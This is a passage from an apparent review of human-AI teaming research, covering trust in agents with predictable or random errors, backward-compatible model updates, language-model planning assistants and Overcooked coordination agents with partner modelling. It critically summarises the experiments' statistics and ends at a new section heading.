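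The aim of all four imperfect agents varied at random. Two of them also had a systematic error, such as always aiming above and to the right of the missile, and its direction could differ between players. The other two had no such error, so players could not predict which way they would miss next. Daronnat and colleagues ran the agents without people and tuned them until one agent of each kind hit about 70 per cent of the missiles and the other about 30 per cent. For comparison, everyone also played with a flawless agent and with no agent.

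| Partner | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round the player steered | Workload score | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.12 | – | – |
| Unreliable, random errors | 58% | 27.68 | 15.47 | 2.17 |
| Unreliable, systematic errors | 60% | 24.18 | 14.62 | 2.16 |
| Reliable, random errors | 72% | 10.61 | 11.57 | 6.28 |
| Reliable, systematic errors | 82% | 5.34 | 9.64 | 7.82 |
| Flawless | 98% | 1.02 | 4.79 | 10.61 |

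One passage of the paper swaps the labels of the reliable and unreliable agents, but its tables of results use them consistently.

When the agent was reliable, players trusted it more if its errors were systematic. They also spent half as long correcting it, reported less workload and destroyed more missiles. All these differences were statistically significant, and all except the difference in workload were large by the usual standards.

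The player alone destroyed 64 per cent of the missiles, and either reliable agent alone destroyed about 70 per cent. The player and the random agent together destroyed 72 per cent, hardly more than the agent alone, while the player and the systematic agent destroyed 82 per cent. The random agent also led players to waste shots. They destroyed 0.53 missiles per shot with it, compared with 0.57 alone and 0.60 with the systematic agent.

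In the example of the 100 pictures, foresight helped the analyst decide which answers to accept. In the missile game, it probably helped players correct the agent's aim. A player who noticed that the agent always aimed too high and too far right could move the crosshair down and left each time, but would have to judge a random error afresh for every missile. Daronnat and colleagues never asked players to predict where the agent would aim, so their experiment shows what happened when an agent became more predictable, but not how accurate the players' partner models were.

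### Did predictability raise trust, or did success?

Players with the systematic agent also did better at the game. They may have trusted it more because they could foresee its errors, or because they had saved more cities with less effort. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since both the agent's errors and the team's results differed between the two conditions.

Across all the agents, trust had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the time players spent steering, −0.73 with workload and 0.61 with the share of missiles destroyed. These figures are compatible with either explanation. They also include the flawless agent and the two poor ones, so they partly reflect that people trust a good agent more than a bad one. A better test would keep the joint result the same, perhaps by sending slightly harder missiles to players who had the systematic agent. Another would have people watch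 the agents without playing, predict the next aim and then rate their trust.

Under Lee and See's definition, trust concerns how much an agent will help. The systematic agent did help more, so players' extra trust in it was appropriate, even if they based their ratings only on the score. If trust should instead match how accurate an agent is on its own, players should have trusted the two reliable agents equally, because they were equally accurate.

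With the unreliable agents, systematic errors made no difference to trust. Both ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference. Players steered for about as long as they did with no agent, so they were mostly aiming for themselves. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge that they made these agents perform too poorly for players to notice how the errors differed. Players reported a slightly lower workload with the systematic agent, however. Predictability may therefore increase trust only in an agent that is good enough to be worth using, but an experiment with two levels of reliability can't show how good the agent must be.

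Daronnat and colleagues also tried to infer trust from gameplay records, so that an agent could one day monitor it without interrupting anyone. Their best model combined steering time, performance, difficulty, workload, age and gender, and appeared to explain 91.5 per cent of the variation in trust. That figure is probably too high. By the same measure, age alone explained 69 per cent, even though its correlation with trust was only 0.08. A regression without a constant term can produce such figures, because any predictor with consistently positive values then seems to explain much of the variation.

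### Learning when a machine errs

A person can benefit from predictable errors only after working out the pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) watched people do this with Marvin, the imaginary fault detector from their experiments on updates. Players saw objects of different shapes, colours and sizes, and after each decision they found out what they had won or lost. The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the objects on their own.

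This learning can be uneven, as one player's record shows. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers for small blue circles and lost money several more times. She learned to override those too, then made another mistake on a small red one. After that, she treated all small circles alike and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Each one cost 16 cents, as much as she could earn from four correct answers.

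Bansal and colleagues varied how complicated the pattern of errors was. Players scored higher when a single combination of features predicted the errors, such as "red and square", than when either of two combinations did, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, since players then had more possible rules to consider.

However, adding conditions to a single combination raised the scores. A rule about small red squares is longer than a rule about red squares, so this result doesn't fit the idea that shorter rules are better. Bansal and colleagues attribute it to the errors becoming more specific. A more specific rule may also apply to fewer objects, which would have given players fewer errors to avoid.

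They also made the pattern less strict. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule but right about all the others. The share of players who made the best choice rose over time, though learning was harder than with a strict rule. In another version, he was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half.

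Players in this last version also had less to gain from learning. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the rule earned 4 cents when he was always right there, but an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) when he was right 85 per cent of the time. Even a player who knew the rule perfectly and accepted only the answers outside it would have lost 16 cents on about one in seven of them. The poor results may therefore reflect weak and confusing rewards as well as difficulty in finding the pattern.

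Each condition had 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried but never found the rule, so the results may overstate how easily people learn. Players also got immediate feedback on every decision, whereas an analyst who marks a picture as showing no vehicle may not find out for weeks, or ever, that she was wrong.

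Errors can also follow a strict rule and still look random to a person. Bansal and colleagues point out that a machine and its user may have access to different information. If the analyst's AI agent always fails when the camera's sensor is warm, and she can't see the temperature, she will find its errors unpredictable. A temperature reading beside each picture could make them predictable to her without any change to the agent.

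### Using and sharing a partner model

People can sometimes use a model of their AI partner to prevent its failures, as well as to decide whether to accept its answers. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers deliberately built flaws into the AI. One version stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood such a flaw could choose when to switch the AI on, or use their own units to lure enemies out of that part of the map and prevent the failure.

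In that study, better mental models were correlated with better results. Either may have caused the other, or both may depend on skill at the game. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* has the same limitation. People who won more often had better estimates of the AI agent's abilities, but the researchers probed those estimates after the game. Good estimates may have helped people win, or winning may have shown them more of what the agent could do. The experiments with Marvin provide stronger evidence about cause and effect because the researchers controlled how easy the errors were to learn.

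A developer can also tell people about an AI system's weaknesses directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which describe how a system performs on particular groups of cases. The analyst might be told that her system "often misses vehicles at dusk", so she wouldn't have to learn this by trial and error. The descriptions can cover only weaknesses the developer has found, and the analyst still has to recognise the cases and remember the warning. Daronnat and colleagues cite a 2008 threat-assessment experiment by Fan and colleagues in which information about an agent's errors helped people calibrate their trust and perform better, but too much of it quickly overloaded them.

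### What an update can cost

In the Marvin game, a player can lose far more from an update than she can gain. Suppose she knows the rule for Marvin's errors perfectly. Out of 100 objects, she accepts the 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent, and she keeps using the old rule. If the 15 remaining errors are among the 20 she already avoids, she still earns $3.20, and she can earn up to 20 cents more once she discovers the improvement. If all 15 errors are instead among the answers she accepts, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents, which is $3.00 less than before.

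In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the updates that hurt teams introduced errors in cases where players had learned to trust Marvin. A compatible update might instead narrow his errors from all blue squares to only small ones. Players who kept overriding him on all blue squares would do no worse than before.

Bansal and colleagues distinguish two standards for an update. A locally compatible update is still right in every case where the old version was right and a particular user trusted it. A globally compatible update is still right in every case the old version got right. A developer with thousands of users can't track each one's partner model, so the global standard is more practical, but it is stricter than any one user needs. For example, an analyst who studies all dusk pictures herself is unaffected if an update introduces new errors on them.

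The classifiers they retrained in the ordinary way fell well short of the global standard. Even the best preserved only 76 per cent of the old version's correct answers. To penalise new errors, Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance is the new classifier's loss on the cases that the old one got right, and λ sets the weight of this loss in training. When λ is zero, the old classifier has no effect on training. As λ rises, new errors are penalised more heavily than errors the old classifier also made. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's predictions, but this also pushed it to copy the old one's mistakes.

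These classifiers and Marvin each gave one of two answers. A system that writes text or draws diagrams can fail in many more ways, and users may not be able to tell whether the system or their own instructions caused a failure. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that it is unclear how far findings on older decision aids apply to such systems.

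### Errors on easy tasks

Without other information, people may assume that the same tasks are hard for a machine as for them. This assumption is often wrong for modern AI systems, which may fail to count the letters in a common word yet summarise vast amounts of text. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that people who see how an AI system performs on one task often fail to update their predictions for a different task.

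An experiment with 577 adults in the United States tested the hypothesis that people are more reluctant to use a tool that fails on easy tasks than one that fails on hard tasks. Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a row of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. Before seeing each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, and they earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The tool made one, three or five errors, which fell on the simplest diagrams in half the conditions and on the most complex in the other half.

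Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. This procedure rewards honest bids, because people who bid more than the chance is worth to them may overpay, while those who bid less may miss a bargain.

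The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The bids responded only weakly to the error rate participants had seen. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had observed, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten, 35 after three and 25 after five. Between one error and five, the value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like poor resolution. Dislike of risk and participants' doubts about their own ability to write instructions may explain part of the gap, since both were good reasons to bid less.

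People's attitudes also differed somewhat from their behaviour. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy tasks did have a worse effect than errors on hard ones. The evidence for this is modest, because the p-value of 0.036 came from a test for an effect in only one direction. It would be about 0.07 in a test for an effect in either direction.

To explain the results, Anthis and colleagues separate alignment from clarity. Alignment is how closely a tool's abilities match what the user expected beforehand, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Neither requires a tool to resemble a person. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because its behaviour matches their expectations so well. The two conditions in the diagram experiment differed in alignment, but probably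 not much in clarity, because "fails on simple diagrams" was about as easy to notice as "fails on complex diagrams".

The small difference between them is therefore compatible with the view that people mind unpredictable errors more than errors a human wouldn't make, but it doesn't establish this, because no group saw errors without a pattern. The main comparisons also used average bids, which could hide what participants had learned. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and her average might have been the same as if she had learned nothing.

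Human-AI teams often fail to reach "strong synergy", in which the team does better than either the person or the AI system alone, and Anthis and colleagues link this failure to people's poor responses to errors. Players with the reliable, systematic agent in the missile game appear to have reached strong synergy, at 82 per cent compared with 64 for the player alone and about 70 for the agent alone. That agent's errors were much simpler than a typical language model's, since a player had to learn only one direction.

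### Trusting a language model's plan

An agent that announces its actions in advance should be easier to predict than one that does not. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied such an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for a task, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms or booking flights, then carried it out in a simulated environment. The 248 participants each worked through six tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

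He and colleagues chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average calibration score was about 0.5 in all four groups, the same as a participant would get by trusting every plan.

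In the two groups that could not edit plans, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones (86 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent). One participant wrote that the plans "look nice". All the plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required, so the flawed ones looked much like the sound ones.

In the currency task, most participants did not use what they had been told about the assistant. The task called for two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it would leave out one of them. In a tutorial, He and colleagues had explained this limit, so participants could have foreseen the failure. Only 11 to 20 per cent of those who could not edit the plan distrusted it. Nobody in those groups got a correct result, because they could not split the step, but even among people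 who could split it, only 10 to 13 per cent did.

He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, as debugging makes programmers look harder at code. Editing didn't help people calibrate their trust, and on average it worsened all three plans that were already sound. In the alarm task, the assistant succeeded 95 per cent of the time when participants only watched, but 75 per cent when they could edit the plan. Correcting the assistant's actions was more useful in planning a trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6 to 23 per cent. People with more control also reported a higher workload and less confidence.

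Even when the plan was fully correct, the assistant failed in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. To predict the outcome, a user would have needed to know both the plan and how the assistant turned each step into an action.

People were somewhat better at judging whether to trust the assistant once they had watched it work. Their trust in the plan had a correlation of only 0.06 with the plan's quality, while their trust in the execution had a correlation of 0.26 with it. This improvement helps someone who is checking finished work, but it would come too late to stop an assistant from exchanging the wrong amount of money.

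Participants who reported more experience with language models rated the assistant as more understandable and predictable, with a correlation of 0.31. But their experience had almost no correlation with calibrated trust in the plans (0.05) and a slightly negative correlation with calibrated trust in the execution (−0.12, not statistically significant). Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were significantly worse calibrated about the execution (−0.20). Questionnaire ratings of predictability may therefore measure familiarity more than any ability to foresee what the agent will do.

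GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the study appeared, and current agents would handle many of these tasks correctly. Their users would see fewer errors, but would also have fewer chances to learn what those errors have in common. Flawed plans could also be harder to spot if the model writes more convincingly. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, reports that direct comparisons of error patterns are still scarce.

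## Experiments with agents that model their human partners

A machine can also learn to predict people. Many experiments that test this use *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The kitchens are narrow, so the cooks can easily block each other. They can also both go for a dish when a pot still needs an onion.

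### Why agents trained with their own copies fail with people

Agents often learn games through self-play, in which an agent plays many games with a copy of itself and the learning algorithm gradually makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This has produced strong players of competitive games such as Go and StarCraft. When an agent's strategy assumes that an opponent will play perfectly, the opponent's mistakes can only help the agent.

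An agent that expects the other player to play perfectly can do badly in a cooperative game. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent makes a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, the agent makes a move that would earn the team 8 points if its partner replied perfectly, but the partner blunders and the team gets 1 point, the worst result in the game.

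An agent that trains with a copy of itself can fail even when its human partner makes no mistakes. Suppose the two practise in a ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise. By chance, both go clockwise slightly more often at first. Collisions waste time, so each adapts to the other, and soon both always go clockwise. The agent then never meets anyone coming the other way, so it never learns how to respond. Walking anticlockwise is just as sensible, but a person who does so will collide with the agent.

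Carroll and colleagues saw this happen when their self-play agents repeatedly collided with people until the person gave way, as in the corridor problem but with only one side adapting. In another kitchen, the agents had learned to use only the upper of two pots. When a person filled the lower one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the upper one.

A self-play agent in effect uses itself as the model of its partner. Carroll and colleagues tested this model by checking how well each agent's rule for choosing actions predicted what people did. The self-play agents predicted people poorly.

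### Training with a simulated person

To give an agent a better model, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They trained a small neural network on half of the games to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. For any state of the kitchen, the network gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. This produces a habit model of the players rather than a goal model.

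They then trained the agent with this simulated person as its partner. The simulated person's habits did not change during training, so the agent could treat them as a fixed part of the kitchen, like the cooking time, and learn the best response. In most kitchens the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the simulated partner. Agents that started with a competent simulated partner tended to let it do all the work.

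Carroll and colleagues used the other half of the recordings to build a second simulated person for testing. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with this new partner. Agents that had trained with the first simulated person did far better with the second than the self-play agents did.

The same tests showed that a wrong partner model can do harm. One agent calculated its best plan from the model's exact predictions instead of learning by trial and error. When its partner behaved differently, the pair often repeated the same moves for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

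All of these results come from agents paired only with other agents. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one of three agents: one trained through self-play, one trained in a population of three agents that practised with one another, and one trained with the simulated person. In three of the five kitchens, people scored higher with the agent trained with the simulated person. In the remaining two, they scored about as well with it as with the better of the other agents. Overall, it was significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

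Those figures leave out games in which people mostly got in the agent's way instead of cooperating, apparently to see what would break it. With these games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense for measuring cooperation, but people outside a laboratory will probably test such agents in the same way.

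The advantage was also smaller with people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn how the agent behaves. Some agents kept carrying soup through a particular corner, and people noticed and stayed out of the way. In those games the team did better because the person had learned to predict the agent, even though the agent's model of the person was as poor as before.

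The agent trained with the simulated person had no advantage in two kitchens, and in both the simulated person imitated real players very poorly. This fits the idea that accurate prediction produces the benefit. However, the only evidence is a comparison of five kitchens, and Carroll and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the results.

A simpler explanation is that the agent benefited from variety in training. The simulated person acted more erratically than a copy of the agent would have, so the agent experienced a wider range of situations. This might have helped even if the simulated person had not resembled people at all. Carroll and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because training in a population should also provide variety, yet the population agent did badly. But that population had only three agents, so it did not offer much variety.

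### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, provided much more variety without using recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. They first trained 32 agents through self-play, each from different random settings. Because the agents never trained together, they developed different habits, so some might walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. Strouse and colleagues saved three versions of each agent: untrained, about half as good as the finished agent, and fully trained. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.

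In the second stage, a new agent practised with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. It wasn't told which partner it had, but its network had a memory, so it could observe what the partner did and respond.

The new agent did much better when its training pool included unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones. In tests with a simulated person, the pair delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained agents. When the test partner moved at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent trained only with skilled partners gets no practice in helping beginners. The number of agents used to build the pool mattered less. With the simulated person, a pool built from 4 agents led to 8.4 soups per game, compared with 10.6 for 32 agents and 10.8 for 128.

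In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners and earned 10 cents per soup delivered. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups per participant, or between three and four per game. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained through self-play, agents trained in a population of 32, or agents trained with a simulated person (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

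After every two games, participants said which of the last two partners they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over each of the others, though only narrowly over the agent trained with a simulated person (p = 0.047). They also preferred the agent trained with a simulated person to the population agent (p = 0.003), even though they delivered about as many soups with each, so people evidently care about more than the score. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck.

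These results support, at least in part, the simpler explanation of Carroll and colleagues' findings. An agent can work well with people without training on human data, provided its training partners differ enough from one another. But human data may still be useful. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of the data to build the simulated person for training. A more accurate simulation might have produced a better agent, and they suggest combining the two methods.

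It is also unclear how much the Fictitious Co-Play agent predicted its partners' behaviour. It may have used its memory to work out what kind of partner it had and what that partner would do next, or it may have learned a flexible way of cooking that suited almost everyone. For example, it divided its work almost equally between two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. That habit avoids clashes with many partners and requires no prediction.

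The 96 partners differed in habits and skill but all had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of a person with a different goal, who disliked onions and tried to make tomato soup in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes training agents with partners who have different preferences, including some that lower the score.

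Later researchers also sought more variety in habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared four agents in games with 25 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, only the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, scored higher with these people than an expert human partner would have been expected to (p = 0.045). An expert partner is a demanding benchmark, but the result covers one kitchen and is only just statistically significant.

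### What an average score can hide

If a team normally scores 200 points but scores nothing in one game out of 200, because the person stops to answer the door and the agent fails to adapt, the team's average falls only to 199. A study with 60 or 114 participants might include no such games, or too few to affect the result, but a product with a million users would produce them every day.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, looked for such failures directly. In preliminary tests with real people, players differed so much that clear results would have required very large samples. The researchers therefore borrowed the unit test from software engineering, in which a programmer specifies an awkward case and the correct response to it. They placed agents in situations where the right action was obvious and checked whether the agents took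 it in time.

Some tests changed the state of the kitchen. For example, a dish the agent needed was already on the counter, or the agent was holding something useless. Others changed the behaviour of the partner, who might block the onion supply or insist on walking through the agent's spot. In the hardest group, the partner stood still or moved at random, and the agent had to remember what it had seen to realise that it should take over.

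None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65 per cent of these tests. A hand-programmed agent did much better. It listed the remaining tasks, picked one and planned a route. It passed 86 per cent of the tests with unusual kitchens, 95 per cent of those with unusual partners and 75 per cent of those that called for memory, although it had almost no memory.

This is to be expected from the distinction between habit models and goal models, since an agent that works out what still needs doing can act sensibly in a kitchen it has never seen. However, the same researchers wrote the tests and the programmed agent, so both may reflect the same ideas about sensible behaviour. They used the agent to check that the tests were reasonable, not to show that planning is better.

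Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average score with 20 simulated partners, and the two measures often conflicted. When training games began from varied situations taken from games between people, agents passed more tests, but their average scores stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of cloned and programmed partners raised the average score without making agents more robust overall. A developer who looked only at average scores would have rejected the varied starting situations, even though they prepared agents better for unusual situations.

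More variety among partners did not always help either, although Strouse and colleagues had succeeded with 96 varied partners. A population of cloned partners improved both measures, but a population of programmed ones had no effect or made things worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the programmed partners differed too much for the agent to learn to handle them all.

Every partner in these tests was simulated. A real person might make up for an agent that freezes by walking round it or doing its job, but the tests don't count this. They measure whether an agent can cope alone for a few seconds, whereas resilience is the whole team's ability to recover. To study resilience, experimenters have to make something go wrong in a team that includes a person.

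### Learning together

In the kitchen studies, the agents had finished training before they played with people. At most, they could remember what had happened earlier in the game. The people kept learning, so in any pair only the human's model of their partner could improve much. Two training methods for human-robot teams let both sides learn.

In cross-training, teammates swap roles for a time. Nikolaidis and Shah adapted this method from human teams for a person and a robot. In the drone crew, the photographer might fly the aircraft for a few passes while the pilot's software operated the camera. She would learn how little warning a pilot gets before a turn, and her flying would give the software examples of how she wants the aircraft flown.

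In perturbation training, which Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah applied to human-robot teams, the team practises variations of a task. The drone crew might practise in strong wind, with a slow camera and with waypoints that arrive late. A photographer who had only flown in calm air might conclude that the pilot always turns five seconds after she confirms a picture. After practising the variations, she might realise that the pilot turns once the aircraft is steady, which usually takes five seconds, so she could still predict the turn on a day when steadying takes ten.

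These methods are directly relevant to whether mutual models help with unexpected events, because they are meant to teach partners something that carries over to new situations. A fair test would train some teams on several variations and others on just one for the same total time, then give every team a variation that none had practised.

Even a clear result would not show whether the partners had learned about each other or had each become better at the task through practice. To find out, experimenters could give some people a robot that had trained equally long with someone else. If these new pairs did as well as the original ones, the benefit would have come from general skill, whereas a worse performance would mean that the original partners had learned something about each other.

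### Can language models infer what a partner wants?

The agents in the kitchen studies of 2019 and 2021 were small networks that could only cook. A language model has already learned a good deal about people when it joins a team, so it may infer a partner's goal without thousands of practice games. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this with the kind of unclear instructions that people often give.

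The task takes place on a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and gems. One character, the principal, wants a particular gem and gives an instruction to the agent, which has to help. In one scenario, the principal walks to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem behind that door is also behind a yellow door. An agent that takes the request literally fetches only the red key, while an agent that infers the goal fetches both keys. The instructions are clear in 8 of the 20 scenarios, leave out necessary information in 6, and have more than one possible meaning in the other 6.

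Saad and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-3-27B and 52 people, and scored how well each inferred the goal, chose actions and planned. With the best prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the people. But that prompt contained seven worked examples of the reasoning, while the people received the information in a simpler prompt, which had two. The result therefore doesn't show that the models match people without extra help.

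In this experiment, the 52 people took the agent's place and the principal was simulated, so no person worked with an AI agent. The results concern the ability to infer a goal from an instruction. They do not show whether a team benefits from that ability, since a real principal could notice a misunderstanding and say "no, both keys".

### A theory-of-mind module in a real team

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such inferences help real teams. Participants worked with an agent based on GPT-4o mini to make burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen. Teams earned 15 to 25 points for each burger and lost 10 for each wrong or missed order. If nobody took the cooked beef off the heat in time, the pan caught fire.

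A language model would be too slow to choose every step, so ordinary program rules controlled the agent from moment to moment. At short intervals, the language model processed the recent game and could change the agent's priorities. The theory-of-mind module was a separate request to the same model. About six times per game, it processed the whole game so far and produced a note of up to 100 words about the person's habits and plans, with advice on how to adapt. The agent used this note when choosing its actions and messages. The version without the module had no notes but was otherwise the same.

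Each participant played three games with the module and three without. They knew that there were two agents, which had different colours, but not how else the agents differed. Zhang and colleagues also divided participants into four groups according to who could send messages. They analysed data from 68 participants after excluding people who had not taken part properly.

| Who could send messages | Average team score without the module | Average team score with the module |
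|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| The person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| The agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module had no significant effect on the score in any group, but people agreed more strongly that "the agent understands me" when it was on. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. They also agreed slightly more that they understood the agent. That difference was statistically significant, but at 0.18 of a standard deviation it was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

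People's ratings suggested that they felt understood by the agent, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the notes described them correctly. Their printed example describes a person who seems to complete the most urgent orders first, and includes advice that the agent do the same. The agent already did this by default, so the advice can't have changed much. People also rated their own understanding of the agent, but such ratings may not reflect an ability to predict what an agent will do, as He and colleagues found with their planning assistant.

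Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested the module without people, pairing the agent with a partner that followed fixed rules for ten games with the module and ten without. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without, and they concluded that the module significantly improved performance. But scores typically varied by 25 to 30 points from game to game, and with so few games, the difference would not be significant in an ordinary t-test on these figures (t is about 1.6).

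If the improvement was real, people may have made it unnecessary by adapting to the agent. A person can make way for the agent or take over a job it neglects, which a partner that follows fixed rules cannot do. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their kitchen experiments, where the performance gap between agents also shrank once people took part.

Zhang and colleagues' performance measure may also have hidden a benefit. They used each participant's best score out of three games, to reduce the influence of poor early attempts as people learned. However, a partner model might help mainly by preventing bad games. Suppose a team scores 180, 175 and 90 without the module and 180, 175 and 160 with it. The best score is 180 in both cases, but the average rises from 148 to 172.

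Participants described two ways of making sense of the agent. Some formed a habit model by looking for regular sequences, such as whether it always did one thing right after another. Others formed a goal model by looking at how it divided the work, and might conclude that it was cooking beef because the participant was chopping lettuce. The second group paid more attention to whether the agent had understood them, so they may have had the most to gain from an agent that had.

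### A larger effect in a later study

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects on the score. Its agent also cooks, and it combines two language models. A small, fast one chooses the agent's next task, such as chopping a tomato. A large, slower one, GPT-4o, first infers what the partner knows about the rules and recipes. It then infers the partner's style, for example whether they complete whole orders alone or specialise in one job, and finally what they intend to do next. The fast model uses these conclusions when choosing the agent's task.

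In the first experiment, Li and colleagues compared three agents: the full agent, the same agent without its partner-modelling steps, and HLAgent, an earlier agent designed to follow a person's commands. Each agent played five times in each kitchen with a person who followed a fixed strategy. The partners could not exchange messages, so HLAgent received no commands.

| Agent | Ring kitchen | Bottleneck kitchen | Quick kitchen |
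|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |
| Agent without partner modelling | 44 | 23 | 9 |

The very large difference between the first and last rows probably exaggerates what partner modelling can add. Without those steps, the agent repeated tasks, blocked the way and let food burn, and it scored far below HLAgent. The small model seems to have needed the large one's conclusions for basic competence as well as for information about its partner. The full agent scored 22, 41 and 17 points more than HLAgent. The gain was largest in the bottleneck kitchen, where a narrow passage makes it most useful to know where a partner is going. But the two agents also differed in other ways, so partner modelling may not account for all of the gain.

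This may also explain why the effect was so much larger than in Zhang and colleagues' study. Their agent had program rules that let it cook reasonably well without any notes about the person, so partner modelling could improve only the coordination, much of which the person could handle.

In a second experiment, 30 people played with each agent in their own way. The full agent again had the highest average scores in all three kitchens. People rated it about 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 to 3.2 for HLAgent and 2.0 to 2.2 for the agent without partner modelling. These ratings combine questions about the agent's skill, how smoothly the team worked and how well the agent understood people, so they can't show whether people felt better understood or just had a more capable partner. Li and colleagues report no significance tests for either experiment.

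Both studies used language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may make better and faster inferences, and speed matters in a game where a conclusion can be out of date within seconds. But people would still adapt to poor partners, so partner modelling would have to improve on what teams already achieve through that adaptation.

### Messages in a busy kitchen

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, allowing messages lowered teams' scores, and this effect was clearer than that of the theory-of-mind module. Teams scored highest when nobody could send messages and 13 to 16 points lower, about the value of one lettuce burger, when both the person and the agent could. Teams in which both could send messages also averaged 0.77 more failures per game, such as missed orders and fires, than teams in which only the person could.

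Most participants sent fewer than one message per game. To send one, they had to take a hand off the game controls and click a button with the mouse. Communication in the two-way teams was therefore mostly short messages from the agent while the person tried to cook. Many participants said they found it hard to pay attention to these messages and watched what the agent did instead. Some also noticed that the agent's actions did not match its messages.

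Participants who did read the agent's messages described them as helpful. When the agent announced that it was preparing a particular burger, they could leave that order alone. But reading the messages took attention away from cooking, and participants could often get the same information by looking, because both cooks could see the whole kitchen. The result may not apply to teams whose members cannot see each other work, such as the navigator and pilot of a drone.

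## Team experiments on communication

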